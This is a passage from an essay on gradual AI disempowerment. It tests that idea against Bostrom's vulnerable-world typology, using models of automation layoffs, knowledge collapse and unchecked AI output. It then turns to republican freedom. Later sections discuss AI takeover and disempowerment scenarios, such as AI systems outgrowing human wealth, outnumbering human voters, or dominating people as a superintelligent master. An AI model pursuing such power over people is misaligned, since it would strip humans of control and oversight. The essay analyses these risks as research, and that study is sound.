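Bostrom has in mind several regimes that each harm their own population and together reach the threshold for devastation. That threshold is 15 per cent of humanity, or about 1.2 billion people. Only India and China have that many, so most rulers could not cause such a disaster alone. A choice that is catastrophic for everyone under a regime could still be rational for its ruler.

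The interests of ruler and citizens can diverge even if the ruler kills no one. Even if the ruler used the wealth from automation to keep everyone comfortable, citizens would be better off only as long as the ruler wanted them to be.

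## Two economic models in which delegation pays each user and harms the group

In the example of the two accounting firms, each firm that switches to AI takes clients from the other. A firm can also hurt its rivals without taking their customers, because the workers it replaces have less to spend, and some of that lost spending would have gone to the rivals.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models this idea mathematically. An industry has N identical firms. People do all the work at first, and then each firm decides what share of its tasks to hand to AI. Every firm can see how layoffs will affect spending, so none automates out of ignorance.

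Besides the number of firms, the result depends on three quantities.

- The saving, s, is what a firm saves on each task it automates: the wage minus the cost of the AI.
- The demand loss, ℓ, is the amount by which each automated task reduces spending on the industry's products.
- The friction, k, measures how quickly automation gets harder as a firm moves from its easiest tasks to its hardest.

Suppose a task pays a wage of 1, and a replaced worker recovers 30 per cent of that through a new job or benefits, and so loses 0.7. If workers spend half their income on the industry's products, the industry loses 0.35 in sales, so ℓ is 0.35.

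### Ten firms and their customers

When a firm has automated a share a of its tasks, automating slightly more saves it s and costs it k × a in friction. It also loses some revenue, but only ℓ/N, because all N firms share the fall in spending. Its extra profit is therefore s − ℓ/N − k × a, and it keeps automating until this reaches zero:

a = (s − ℓ/N) / k

The other firms' choices don't appear in this formula, so it gives the firm's best choice however much its rivals automate. If the firms could decide together, they would count the whole of ℓ and choose a smaller share:

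a = (s − ℓ) / k

(Neither share can be below zero or above one.)

Suppose there are ten firms, k is 1, and AI costs 0.3 per task, so s is 0.7. Each firm automates 0.7 − 0.035, or 66.5 per cent, of its tasks. The firms' total profit would be highest if each automated 0.7 − 0.35, or 35 per cent. The table shows how different levels of automation change profits and wages, compared with no automation.

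| Share of tasks automated | Change in profit per task | Workers' income |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% |
| 35% (best for the firms jointly) | +0.061 | 76% |
| 66.5% (ten firms choosing separately) | +0.012 | 53% |
| 70% (a very large number of firms) | 0 | 51% |

The ten firms end up with about a fifth of the gain they could have had. With a very large number of firms, competition eliminates the gain, even though each firm makes its most profitable choice.

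Each task a firm automates costs the other nine firms a combined 0.315, however many tasks it has already automated. The first task saves the firm more than that, so the ten firms' joint profit rises. But friction reduces the firm's gain from each further task. Once it has automated half its tasks, it gains only 0.165 from the next one, and joint profit falls by 0.15. Every automated task therefore harms the other firms, but only tasks past 35 per cent reduce joint profit.

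The 35 per cent figure excludes the effect on workers. If a dollar of wages counted even half as much as a dollar of profit, the best amount of automation in this example would be none.

The outcome is worse for the firms if AI is expensive but easy to install. Suppose AI costs 0.7 per task, so that s is only 0.3, and there is no friction. A firm that automates everything while the other nine keep their staff gains 0.265 per task. If the other nine automate, a firm loses 0.315 per task by keeping its staff and 0.05 by automating too, compared with no automation by any firm. Automating is better by 0.265 in either case, so all ten firms automate fully and each loses 0.05 per task.

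A monopolist would keep its staff, because cutting them would lose it 0.35 in sales and save only 0.3 in costs. But with just two rivals, each would gain by cutting staff, because it would bear only half of the lost sales.

In this second example, every automated task does the same amount of external harm and the same amount of net harm to the industry. This is the simplest of the three cost profiles described earlier, and it fits Bostrom's phrase "slightly damaging".

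### A tax on automation

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated task, equal to the loss the task causes to other firms. This is ℓ × (1 − 1/N), or 0.315 with ten firms. In the first example, the tax cuts the saving from 0.7 to 0.385. A firm already subtracts its own share of the lost sales, 0.035, which leaves 0.35, so it now stops automating at 35 per cent.

Whether the firms favor the tax should depend on where the money goes. If the government returns it to them in equal lump sums, each firm's profit is 0.061 per task above the starting point. If the government keeps it, profit is 0.049 per task below the starting point, which is worse for the firms than having no tax.

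Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas see a good case for spending the money on displaced workers instead. If retraining helped those workers recover 60 per cent of their lost income rather than 30 per cent, ℓ would fall to 0.2 and the tax could fall to 0.18. But the government couldn't then use that money to compensate firms.

The paper finds that none of several other remedies fully solves the problem, because a firm's decision depends on what it gains from automating one more task.

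- A universal basic income gives customers more to spend, but a firm receives its share of that spending whether or not it automates. The extra profit may even attract new firms, and each firm then bears a smaller share of the sales it destroys.
- A tax on profits takes the same fraction of whatever a firm earns, so the most profitable level of automation stays the same.
- Giving workers a share of profits helps a little. In the first example, even if workers received all the profits and spent half of them on the industry's products, firms would still automate 63.6 per cent of their tasks.
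- Retraining shrinks ℓ, but it removes the problem only if displaced workers recover everything they lost.
- A voluntary agreement among nine of the ten firms would bring its members down to 38.5 per cent. Each member could then earn more by breaking the agreement, and its rivals would have trouble finding out.

The tax also has practical problems. Officials would have to decide which tasks count as automated, though payroll and purchasing records might help. If only one country taxed automation, the tax could drive automated work abroad.

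### What happens to the missing money

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a scenario by Citrini Research in which layoffs caused by AI lead to more layoffs, with nothing to stop them. Albrecht objects in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* that this scenario leaves out falling prices. When supply exceeds demand, prices fall, which encourages people to buy more.

Prices fall in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model. Firms produce as much with AI as they did with people, and the price drops until everything sells. The firms are still worse off, because total spending depends on what their customers earn. But lower prices help customers, since someone who kept their job gets more for the same money. The model's totals for profits and wages leave out this gain. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge a similar point, that their measure understates consumers' gains when AI produces more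 than people did.

This matters for deciding whether automation does net harm. In the first example, the first automated task raises the industry's total profit by 0.35, saves customers 0.35 on the same goods, and costs the replaced worker 0.7. The net effect is zero, but it would be a loss of 0.35 if customers were left out. Automating later tasks does cause a net loss, because of the friction involved. In the second example, the same calculation gives a net loss of 0.4 for every task. If the worker's recovered income comes from a new job, the loss arises because the firm spends 0.7 on AI to replace a worker who then produces only 0.3 elsewhere.

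The model also covers only one industry. Owners who save on wages may spend the money elsewhere, so other industries could gain the sales that this one loses. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect that adding more industries would make the outcome worse, since laid-off workers would spend less in all of them, but they do not demonstrate this.

In one variation of the model, layoffs push wages down, so firms save less by automating and automate less, but the problem disappears only once people earn little more than the machines cost. In another, AI produces more per task, which intensifies the race to automate. Each firm hopes to win a larger share of the market, but their shares stay the same when all of them automate equally.

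The model's result depends on displaced workers ending up poorer. If they found better-paid jobs, ℓ would be negative and firms would automate too little. Earlier waves of layoffs left many workers with large and lasting losses, which supports the pessimistic assumption, although those losses may be temporary for the economy as a whole. An abstract of the paper, quoted in Unpopular Front's *marx keynes and ai*, places the model in "a transitioning economy".

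Mass layoffs together with falling profits would suggest that the model is right, because a technology that cuts costs would normally raise profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that layoffs have not been large enough to test this, and they describe the problem as a vulnerability rather than a present crisis.

The losses in the model are in profits and wages. The industry's output never falls in the basic version, so the model can't produce the collapse in world GDP that Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilization requires. The model also doesn't include people's influence over the state or culture.

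### Learning that other people use

The firms in that model harm one another within a single period. Harm can also happen more slowly, if AI gives people such good advice that they stop learning and leave less knowledge to those who come after them. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, work out when this would happen.

They distinguish general knowledge, which is useful to everyone in a field, such as how a disease progresses, from context-specific knowledge, which concerns one case, such as a particular patient's symptoms. A good decision needs both, and people often acquire both at once. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug wants to repair their own system, but if they post an explanation online, thousands of others can use it. The programmer has little reason to consider those people when deciding how hard to work on the problem.

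In the model, a new generation makes its decisions in each period. Each person inherits the general knowledge that earlier generations built up and chooses how much effort to put into learning about their own case. AI advises each person on that case but, in the basic version, adds nothing to general knowledge.

Accurate advice makes effort less worthwhile, since the person already knows most of what the effort would have taught them. General knowledge makes effort more worthwhile. For example, a doctor who understands the disease gains more from examining the patient carefully than one who doesn't.

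General knowledge also goes out of date as new diseases appear or markets change. Let X be its precision, which is high when people's errors tend to be small. If a generation's combined effort adds m to it, and the world then changes by an amount D, the next generation inherits a precision given by

1/X(next) = 1/(X + m) + D

For example, if D is 1 and both X and m are 0.5, the right-hand side is 1 + 1 = 2, so X stays at 0.5 because learning replaces what has gone out of date. Now suppose AI advice halves the contribution, m, to 0.25. Precision, X, falls to 0.43 in the next period and would settle at 0.39 if people's effort fell no further. But people with less general knowledge gain less from studying their own case, so they put in less effort and their contribution shrinks again.

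### When the spiral has no floor

Whether general knowledge survives depends on how strongly people respond to the reward for effort. Economists measure this response as an elasticity, the percentage change in effort that follows a 1 per cent change in its reward. The critical elasticity in the model is 4, at which a 10 per cent cut in the reward reduces effort by about a third.

The number 4 comes from comparing the effort needed to preserve general knowledge with the effort people actually make, when that knowledge has almost disappeared. The effort needed is proportional to X². The reward for effort is proportional to the square root of X, so the effort people make is proportional to that square root raised to the power of the elasticity. Both efforts are proportional to the same power of X when the elasticity is 4.

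Suppose general knowledge, X, is already close to zero and falls to a hundredth of that level. The effort needed to maintain it falls to a ten-thousandth. If the elasticity is 2, actual effort falls only to a hundredth, which is more than is needed, so knowledge recovers. If the elasticity is 6, actual effort falls to a millionth, which is too little to maintain the remaining knowledge, so it dies out.

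When the elasticity is above 4 and AI is only moderately accurate, there is a tipping point in the community's general knowledge. If the community starts above it, its knowledge settles at a high level, and if it starts below, its knowledge gradually falls to zero. As AI becomes more accurate, the high level falls and the tipping point rises until the two meet. If accuracy increases any further, general knowledge falls to zero wherever it started.

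The long-run outcome can therefore change abruptly. Just before the two levels meet, a community can still sustain substantial general knowledge, but a slight improvement in AI then makes that impossible. When the elasticity is below 4, there is no such trap. Better AI still erodes general knowledge, but some survives at any finite level of accuracy.

### Why better advice can leave people worse off

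In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, each generation benefits from more accurate advice, given the general knowledge it inherits. The first people to use AI are better off than if AI had not existed, and their gain doesn't depend on getting ahead of a rival. In the second example of the layoff model, by contrast, firms that automate together are immediately worse off.

Long-run welfare can still fall. As advice improves, each further improvement is worth less, because most people would have judged their own case correctly anyway. Meanwhile the loss of general knowledge becomes more costly, because a little more of it is especially valuable when not much is left. Under a fairly mild condition on how well people can judge their own case without help, long-run welfare rises with accuracy up to some best level and falls beyond it. (The best level can also be zero, in which case welfare falls from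 the start.)

The best level of accuracy may be close to the level at which collapse becomes inevitable. In a very large community with an elasticity of 5, it is about 83 per cent of that level by Acemoglu and colleagues' formulas. A regulator who aimed for the best level but overestimated the collapse point by a quarter would permit a collapse.

Acemoglu and colleagues propose a two-phase policy for communities that have a tipping point. First, regulators would block all of AI's personal recommendations, so that people had to learn for themselves and general knowledge could recover. Then they would allow AI but add random errors to its advice, to cap its accuracy permanently at the best level. A community with plenty of general knowledge could skip the first phase, and one whose AI was still below the best accuracy would need no cap.

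The policy can come too late, since the proof assumes that the community still has enough general knowledge to recover without AI. The proof also judges policies by average welfare over an unlimited future, so any losses to people living through a moratorium don't affect the result, even if it lasts ten or a hundred years.

Better sharing of what people learn, through online forums, professional networks and open databases, is a more attractive remedy because it raises welfare in the model without making anyone's advice worse. But in very large communities, the number of people who pool their knowledge must be squared to double the accuracy of AI that the community can withstand. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a short summary of the research, adds that other ways of reducing reliance on AI may also work.

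### Is general knowledge that fragile?

Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate how elastic effort is. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), Kallel and El Louadi consider this the crucial gap, because a collapse requires people to cut their effort sharply. They point out that doctors, lawyers and engineers have licenses and reputations to protect, and many also take pride in their work. Such people may keep learning even when a machine gives good answers. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that compulsory training makes effort less elastic, so some fields could be safe while others are not.

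There is some evidence that people share less knowledge once they have AI. On Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, the number of new questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT appeared, relative to comparable sites. But programmers may have moved the same discussions to private chats and company websites. They may also spend the time they save on harder problems and publish what they find. Kallel and El Louadi suggest comparing teams that receive AI assistants at different times and measuring how much each team contributes to public documentation. This would show only the short-run response, while a collapse depends on what people do over many years.

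A second objection is that AI can produce general knowledge itself. Kallel and El Louadi give the example of AlphaFold, a system whose predictions of protein structures are available to biologists everywhere. AI might also help a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report, so that the same effort adds more to general knowledge.

Acemoglu and colleagues partly answer this objection. In one extension, AI adds a constant amount to general knowledge in every period. General knowledge then never falls to zero, but more accurate personal advice still reduces it. In another, AI gets better at pooling what people learn as its advice improves, and the best accuracy for that advice remains finite as long as the pooling doesn't improve too fast. Neither extension covers the case in which progress in AI both improves its advice and speeds up its discoveries. If the discoveries sped up enough,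 general knowledge could increase even while people learned less.

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that everyone in the model is the same kind of learner and lives for only one period. Real communities include older experts who teach and correct others for reasons other than solving their own problems, so AI advice would give them little reason to stop. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, who helped early human families survive by passing on food and skills. Mathematically, a steady contribution from such experts works like the constant contribution from AI, so general knowledge can no longer fall to zero.

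This is a good reason to doubt a total collapse, but experts start as beginners, so the supply of experts will eventually shrink if beginners stop learning. The same would happen at firms that stop hiring trainee programmers.

Two other assumptions also make the model pessimistic. The first is that knowledge about one's own case is worthless without general knowledge, so even excellent advice can become useless. In real life, a patient can benefit from being told which pill to take without understanding how it works. The second is that the world keeps changing, so what people know goes out of date. This seems realistic for software or financial markets, but much less so for human anatomy.

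Kallel and El Louadi add that the model's categories are too rigid, because people may develop new skills, such as judging a machine's work, that partly replace the ones they lose. They also recall Socrates' fear that writing would ruin people's memories, but acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect because writing stored people's reasoning, while AI can do some of it for them. No company would want to make its product worse by capping its accuracy, and international rules would be hard to enforce. A cap in a single profession might be more practical.

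*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) presents a model in which people's use of AI can also damage later AI systems and, through them, the knowledge people share. In the model, AI-generated text and images become training material for those systems, whose output can then become less varied and less accurate.

### Which kind of damage a user does

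In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a person who relies on AI advice harms nobody alive at the time. One person alone doesn't harm later generations either, because the model treats each individual as an infinitely small part of the community. In a real community of a million people, each person who learned less would leave later generations slightly less general knowledge, which is a tiny external harm.

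Whether a decision to rely on AI also does net harm depends on how much the advice helps the user. By the sum argument, if relying on AI leaves the community worse off overall, at least some of these decisions must do net harm.

The contribution reading describes the process most naturally, since each user's lost effort adds to a shared decline. But both this reading and the risk reading require a danger of devastation, which the model can't establish. It measures welfare on a scale from no useful knowledge to complete success at a task, and it can't convert a fall on that scale into deaths or lost GDP. The harm would depend on which knowledge was lost, since a collapse of medical knowledge would be terrible but one confined to choosing investments would not end civilization.

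### Skipping the check

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, applies similar reasoning to people deciding whether to check AI output. Checking takes time, so a user gains most by skipping it while everyone else checks, and does worst by being the only one who checks. Yet everyone is better off if all check than if none do. Hila argues that careful users can come under pressure to stop checking once most others have stopped, because they can't keep up. Errors then spread, and people gradually lose the ability to spot them. A minority who insist on checking could prevent this, as could audits or rules requiring people to disclose their sources. Each decision to skip the check does external harm, because it leaves other users worse off whether or not they check. At least some of these decisions must also do net harm, but Hila ranks the outcomes without measuring them,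 so it is impossible to say which. The danger Hila describes is a decline in the quality of work and in people's ability to judge it, which is far less severe than the devastation of civilization.

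## Whether losing influence is itself a harm

The layoff model and the model of knowledge collapse both leave out people's influence over institutions, which is what gradual disempowerment would destroy. If that influence is a shared good, like a stable climate, a firm that buys software for sound reasons and harms no customer could still slightly reduce it.

Leverage seems to be shared in this way. A pensioner is safer because soldiers she has never met might refuse to fire on a crowd, and because the government needs taxes from people who still work. She pays nothing for this protection and can't sell it, so a firm that replaces a taxpayer with software has no reason to consider how much protection she loses.

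Neither Bostrom nor Kulveit and his co-authors use this idea to classify handoffs as Type-2b acts, but their work supplies the parts of such an argument:

1. Human leverage protects people from neglect and abuse.
2. Each handoff reduces it slightly.
3. That reduction is damage, even if nobody is yet worse off in any other way.
4. The reductions add up.

If all of this is true, every handoff does some external harm, and these harms add up to the disaster. That would satisfy even a strict reading of "slightly damaging". The claim that leverage protects people is plausible in a modest form, since being needed is one of several reasons institutions treat people well, but the other claims are more doubtful.

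### The first job a power company automates

Suppose a power company employs 1,000 people and needs 600 of them to maintain the supply. A strike stops the supply if at least 401 walk out. The company then replaces its staff one at a time with AI systems, each of which does one person's essential work and never strikes.

| Jobs handed to AI | Staff left | Staff needed to keep the lights on | Share of staff who must strike to stop the supply |
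|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 600 | 40% |
| 100 | 900 | 500 | 45% |
| 500 | 500 | 100 | 80% |
| 599 | 401 | 1 | 100% |
| 600 | 400 | 0 | No strike can stop it |

The first handoff raises the share from 40.10 to 40.14 per cent, which makes a strike very slightly harder to win. By this measure, every handoff reduces leverage, even while the company still needs hundreds of people.

But suppose 70 per cent of the staff join any strike. Strikes then succeed until the company hands over the 428th job. Someone who cares only about whether the staff could win would say the first 427 handoffs took nothing from them.

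The share of staff who must join a strike for it to succeed matters most when nobody knows how many will join, because a larger required share then lowers the chance of winning. So the first handoff to AI probably does reduce the staff's leverage a little, mainly by making a future defeat more likely.

Early delegation to AI might also increase some people's leverage. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in twelve industrialized economies, labor's share of income is above the level that would maximize wages. If so, technology that lowered the share would raise wages. In a competitive market, a wage roughly measures what an employer loses when one worker leaves, so higher wages would give each worker's threat to quit more weight. The paper still warns of political dangers if workers own little of the capital, though it notes that Norway's oil fund plausibly benefits most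 Norwegian citizens.

The gain may not last. The original version of *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which wages rise for a time and then collapse before machines can do everything.

### Winning leverage back

Losses of leverage add up only if people don't regain it. The power company could train human operators again, perhaps because a regulator ordered it to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. On this view, the danger is losing the ability to revise the arrangements, and an AI system doesn't necessarily threaten that ability by doing a job people used to do.

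People can also exchange one kind of leverage for another. Workers who expect to lose the power to strike could use it now to win a legal right to part of the income from automation. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this may only move the problem, because a state that pays most people's incomes gains leverage over them.

Even permanent losses of influence may not add up the way carbon emissions do, because the harm from one loss can depend on whether another has already happened. A government might behave well as long as it needs either its taxpayers or its soldiers. If it automates the army first, citizens are still safe because it needs their taxes. If AI later produces most of the tax revenue too, they lose all their protection at once.

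Kulveit and colleagues do not specify where such thresholds lie. Jedlička also points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. A long pause in AI progress might give people time to rebuild what they had lost.

### A kindly master

Suppose that leverage does shrink for good, but those in power go on treating everyone well. Has anyone been harmed?

Republicans, in the philosophical sense, would say that losing influence is itself a harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives their standard example, a group of slaves whose master mostly leaves them alone. Republicans find it absurd to call these slaves fairly free, or to say that one of them becomes freer by learning to keep the master in a good mood. Both would follow if freedom meant only that nobody interferes with you. The former slave Frederick Douglass wrote that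 "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

Philip Pettit, the philosopher who has done the most to develop this view, describes freedom in *Republicanism* (1997) as non-domination, which means that nobody has the power to interfere in your life arbitrarily. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit, 2024) adds the image of a doorkeeper who can shut any door at will. Even if every door is open, you go through only because he lets you.

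A government that depends on its citizens would hurt itself by restricting their options, which gives them some protection. That protection weakens as the government comes to depend on them less. If freedom is non-domination, which comes in degrees, citizens lose a little freedom as soon as their protection weakens, even if the government never takes advantage of it.

Laws and courts might protect people instead. According to one account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, power is not arbitrary if rules that everyone knows reliably control it and would still do so if circumstances changed. But a constitution protects people less reliably if machines replace the soldiers who might refuse to help a government break it.

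Critics since William Paley in 1785 have suspected that domination is just an obscure name for the risk of interference. Republicans reply that an exceptionally kind master still dominates people, even if he is very unlikely to interfere with them.

Someone who thinks that only welfare matters won't be satisfied with this reply. Suppose a landlord removes the smoke alarms from a block of flats and puts them back a year later, and there is no fire in the meantime. If the tenants never noticed, their year went as it would have with the alarms in place. They ran a risk but came to no harm. On a welfare-only view, a handoff that weakens people's protection is similar. Imposing the risk may be wrong, but the handoff is "slightly damaging" only if that phrase covers risks.

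A welfare-only view can count lost influence as a harm if welfare includes getting what you want and people want a say. Pettit recounts Isaiah Berlin's objection that if freedom were the satisfaction of preferences, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. People who got used to having AI run things might similarly stop wanting a say, and this kind of harm would then disappear even though they had no more power than before.

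Pettit's view does not cover every case either, because he holds that only control by another agent, such as a person or an organization, makes a choice properly unfree. If handoffs give a president or a company power over everyone else, that is domination. If they produce an economy driven by competition with nobody in charge, people may be unable to steer it, but no agent obviously dominates them. Pettit would treat this as a loss of capacity, which is objectionable partly because it can make people easier to dominate.

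If AI systems are agents, they could be the masters. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow 2023) argues that even a superintelligence that wished people well would dominate them, because they could never overthrow it. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck 2024) replies that the same reasoning would give us grounds to hope that God does not exist. Luck thinks people should want as much freedom as is compatible with someone being able to stop them for the right reasons, much as parents can stop their children. But Luck accepts that people would lose some freedom, and argues only that the loss might be worth it. That is a reason to doubt that the handoffs do net harm, but the handoffs could still do external harm to people who valued the freedom they lost.

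### The aristocrats who lost power

Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, thinks that losing influence need not be bad. When Kulveit (2025) posted *Gradual Disempowerment* on an online forum, Barnett replied that aristocrats lost influence as a class during the industrial revolution, but individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off, and most other people gained. Few of us regret the change. Barnett argues that people could likewise trade peacefully with increasingly powerful AI systems and become richer, and that the systems' own interests might deserve moral weight.

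The example shows that a group can lose relative power without being harmed. But much of what the aristocrats lost was power over other people, such as their tenants. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales 2024) distinguishes power over others from the power to do things, which can grow for everyone at once. Power over others is sometimes illegitimate, and in those cases it always comes at someone's expense. A researcher who cures cancer gains power to do things, and so do the patients. Human leverage is largely a defense against other people's power. A republican could welcome the aristocrats' decline and still object if ordinary citizens lost that defense.

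The history of aristocrats also casts doubt on the idea that property protects people. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's observation that England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution with a great deal of capital but lost power to entrepreneurs.

Barnett relies on property, expecting people to live off land, businesses and investments, as retirees do now, with the law protecting them. He points out that any one person today is helpless against the rest of society combined, yet most people don't live in fear of it. Another commenter, Ian Turner, asked whether chimpanzees could have used laws to keep humans out of their habitat, and what would stop AI systems from earning higher returns than people and eventually owning everything.

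Suppose people own 99 per cent of all wealth and AI systems own 1 per cent, and that people's wealth grows by 5 per cent a year while the AI systems' grows by 10 per cent. After 99 years, each side owns half. People are then about 125 times richer than at the start, so Barnett could be right that they gain while losing relative power.

But total wealth has grown about 250-fold. If the price of land has risen just as much, people can afford only half as much land as before. After another 99 years, they own about 1 per cent of the wealth and can afford about 1 per cent of the land. People who are richer on average can therefore still be outbid for something they need. Whether they could still eat would depend on how much food their land produced and what else they could buy.

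People could also lose their say over the law without anyone breaking it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which robots become legal persons, join unions and promise their earnings to charity. They soon do most of the work and most of the buying, and they outnumber human voters.

Barnett's point about the interests of AI systems is harder to answer, because a world in which they flourished might be good. Bales notes that if AI systems had moral status and outnumbered people, it might be just for them to have more influence. But that alone would not be a reason to create such a society. People still deciding whether to make the handoffs can reasonably ask what they would be giving up.

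### How much people would have to lose

Bales distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment. Domination means someone has illegitimate power over you. Incapacitation means losing the ability to build a good life, for instance because you can't get food or shelter. Disenfranchisement means humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilization.

Bales then asks when a takeover by power-seeking AI systems would lead to each of these outcomes. The most radical ones follow only under very strong assumptions, including that the systems are far more capable than people and pursue goals with almost no limit in scale or time. He considers the existing arguments for these assumptions speculative.

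That doesn't refute the case for gradual disempowerment, which doesn't require power-seeking AI. Bales acknowledges that many systems with modest goals might together leave people without the resources they need, as locusts strip a field, but he sets this possibility aside.

Bales's distinctions are still useful, because an argument that handoffs would disenfranchise people does not show that they would incapacitate them. In one of his examples, people keep most of Earth's resources and live well, while AI systems run the rest of the galaxy. Humanity has no say in most of what civilization does, and Bales leaves open whether to call this disempowerment. In *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that such comfort would last, because he expects people not to survive long once AI systems control the future and a growing share of its resources.

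### Rising output and no deaths

In a 2024 discussion of *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Barnett complained that "disempowerment" could describe a world where people receive less than 1 per cent of all income but live very well, or something far worse. The philosopher Leonard Dung replied that both outcomes would be significant, though they differ ethically.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment from a more severe, absolute kind. In relative disempowerment, people may have plenty of money, but their share of economic power shrinks. Crime falls and public services improve, while voting makes less and less difference. Human culture might resemble that of many Indigenous peoples in North America today, who produce remarkable art but have little influence on the countries around them. In absolute disempowerment, people can't afford necessities,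 or live under a state that treats them as a nuisance.

If world output grew a thousandfold while the human share of income fell from 100 per cent to 1 per cent, people would have ten times their present income. If nobody died as a result, this would meet neither of Bostrom's thresholds for the devastation of civilization, which require mass deaths or a long collapse in GDP. Absolute disempowerment could meet the threshold for deaths, but it might never meet the one for GDP, because output could keep rising while people starved.

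Bostrom also mentions an existential-risk version of the hypothesis, in which the default outcome at some level of technology is either that intelligent life from Earth dies out or "the permanent blighting of our future potential" to achieve anything worthwhile. Such blighting can happen without deaths. Bostrom says elsewhere in the paper that a complete and permanent halt to technological development would itself be an existential catastrophe.

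Relative disempowerment could count as a harm if it were permanent. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it would be an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards never fell, because people could no longer direct resources toward the ends they chose. How much would be lost depends largely on whose potential counts. Intelligent life that originated on Earth would include AI systems, and if they built the flourishing civilization that Barnett hopes for, it would have great value even if people weren't in charge of it.

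It would be strange for an outcome to be an existential catastrophe but too mild to count as devastation, and Bostrom's words "at least as bad as" allow it to be both. But he also calls devastation a "destructive event", which is an odd description of a lawful transfer of power over several decades in which everyone gets richer. Someone who cares only about welfare might not consider the transfer a catastrophe at all, unless people would have had much better lives if they had stayed in control.

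## Coordination failure or shared mistake

Suppose gradually handing power to AI would be a catastrophe, and people do it anyway. They might want to stop but be unable to agree on how, as with greenhouse gases. Or they might mistakenly think it is a good idea. These are different kinds of danger in Bostrom's typology, and Type-2b fits the failure to agree much better than it fits the mistake.

A shared error is closer to Type-0, in which a technology carries a hidden risk and leads by default to "inadvertent" devastation. Bostrom counts an unintended disaster as inadvertent only if it comes from bad luck rather than a failure to coordinate. The key actors would have gone ahead even if well coordinated, because they believed that the benefits outweighed the harms. Normally responsible people can cause such a disaster without ill will, after giving a new technology an ordinary amount of scrutiny.

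### A bomb that might ignite the air

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, realized that a nuclear explosion might start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the sea. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the laboratory, ordered calculations, which indicated that the atmosphere would not ignite. The first nuclear test confirmed this in 1945.

A later calculation was wrong. Before the 1954 Castle Bravo test, scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, or 8 at most, because they assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute to the reaction. Both did, and the yield was 15 megatons.

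Bostrom imagines a case, which he calls "Castle Bravissimo", where the scientists had instead made their mistake about the atmosphere, and a nuclear explosion could ignite it. Their oversight would have ended life on Earth in 1945.

This looks like plain bad luck, but Bostrom adds a complication. Suppose the calculations had shown a 1 per cent chance of disaster, and settling the matter would have taken ten more years. The project's leaders would presumably have wanted everyone to wait. But they would have feared that Hitler wouldn't, and might have gone ahead to stop Germany from being the only country with the bomb. The disaster would then fit Type-2a, because powerful actors would have taken a terrible risk under pressure from a rival. (Hitler may have been more worried than they would have guessed. By Albert Speer's account, the physicist Werner Heisenberg discussed a runaway chain reaction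 with him, which may have dampened his enthusiasm for the bomb.)

The same explosion could therefore belong to either type, depending on whether the leaders would have waited if they could have relied on Germany to wait too. Bostrom leaves this open and offers the accelerator accident as a cleaner example of Type-0. He notes that even there, countries competing for prestige may fund more high-energy physics than they otherwise would.

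Coordination failures and shared mistakes need different kinds of prevention. If people want to stop but can't agree to, they need a rule that binds everyone, and more research into the danger may change little. If everyone wrongly thinks the technology is safe, nobody will propose such a rule, and research is the best hope.

### What would people have chosen together?

Bostrom's rule suggests a test for AI handoffs, though he doesn't apply it to them. The test is whether everyone who makes handoffs would go ahead if they could meet, make a decision and enforce it.

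If everyone knows that the total effect is bad but nobody can stop it alone, the problem is a coordination failure, and they would vote to stop. It resembles Type-2b if millions of firms are involved, and Type-2a if a few governments or AI companies make the decisions that matter.

If everyone wrongly believes that the total effect is good, they would vote to continue, so by Bostrom's rule the case resembles Type-0. But the definition of Type-2b doesn't mention what people believe, so the case might fit that type too. In Bostrom's variant with chlorofluorocarbons, the damage to the climate is delayed. If nobody had suspected it, even a well-coordinated world would have used the chemicals, yet he presents the variant as a version of worse global warming. The two types seem to overlap when many people cause a harm that none of them expects.

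A danger can also look less like Type-0 as people learn about it. Jedlička gives fossil fuels as an example of a technology whose risks became clear only once society depended on it. A factory owner who burned coal in 1850 had no reason to want a climate treaty, but an owner today may want one and still burn coal because competitors do.

When people disagree, the result of the imagined vote depends on the voting rule. If 60 of 100 firms think the handoffs are safe and 40 don't, a majority vote would approve them, but a rule that gave every firm a veto would not. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), a paper about what it means to control AI, says that humanity as a whole has "no defined locus of authority" and no explicit objectives. If that is right, there may be no fact about what humanity would have chosen until someone specifies how it would have decided.

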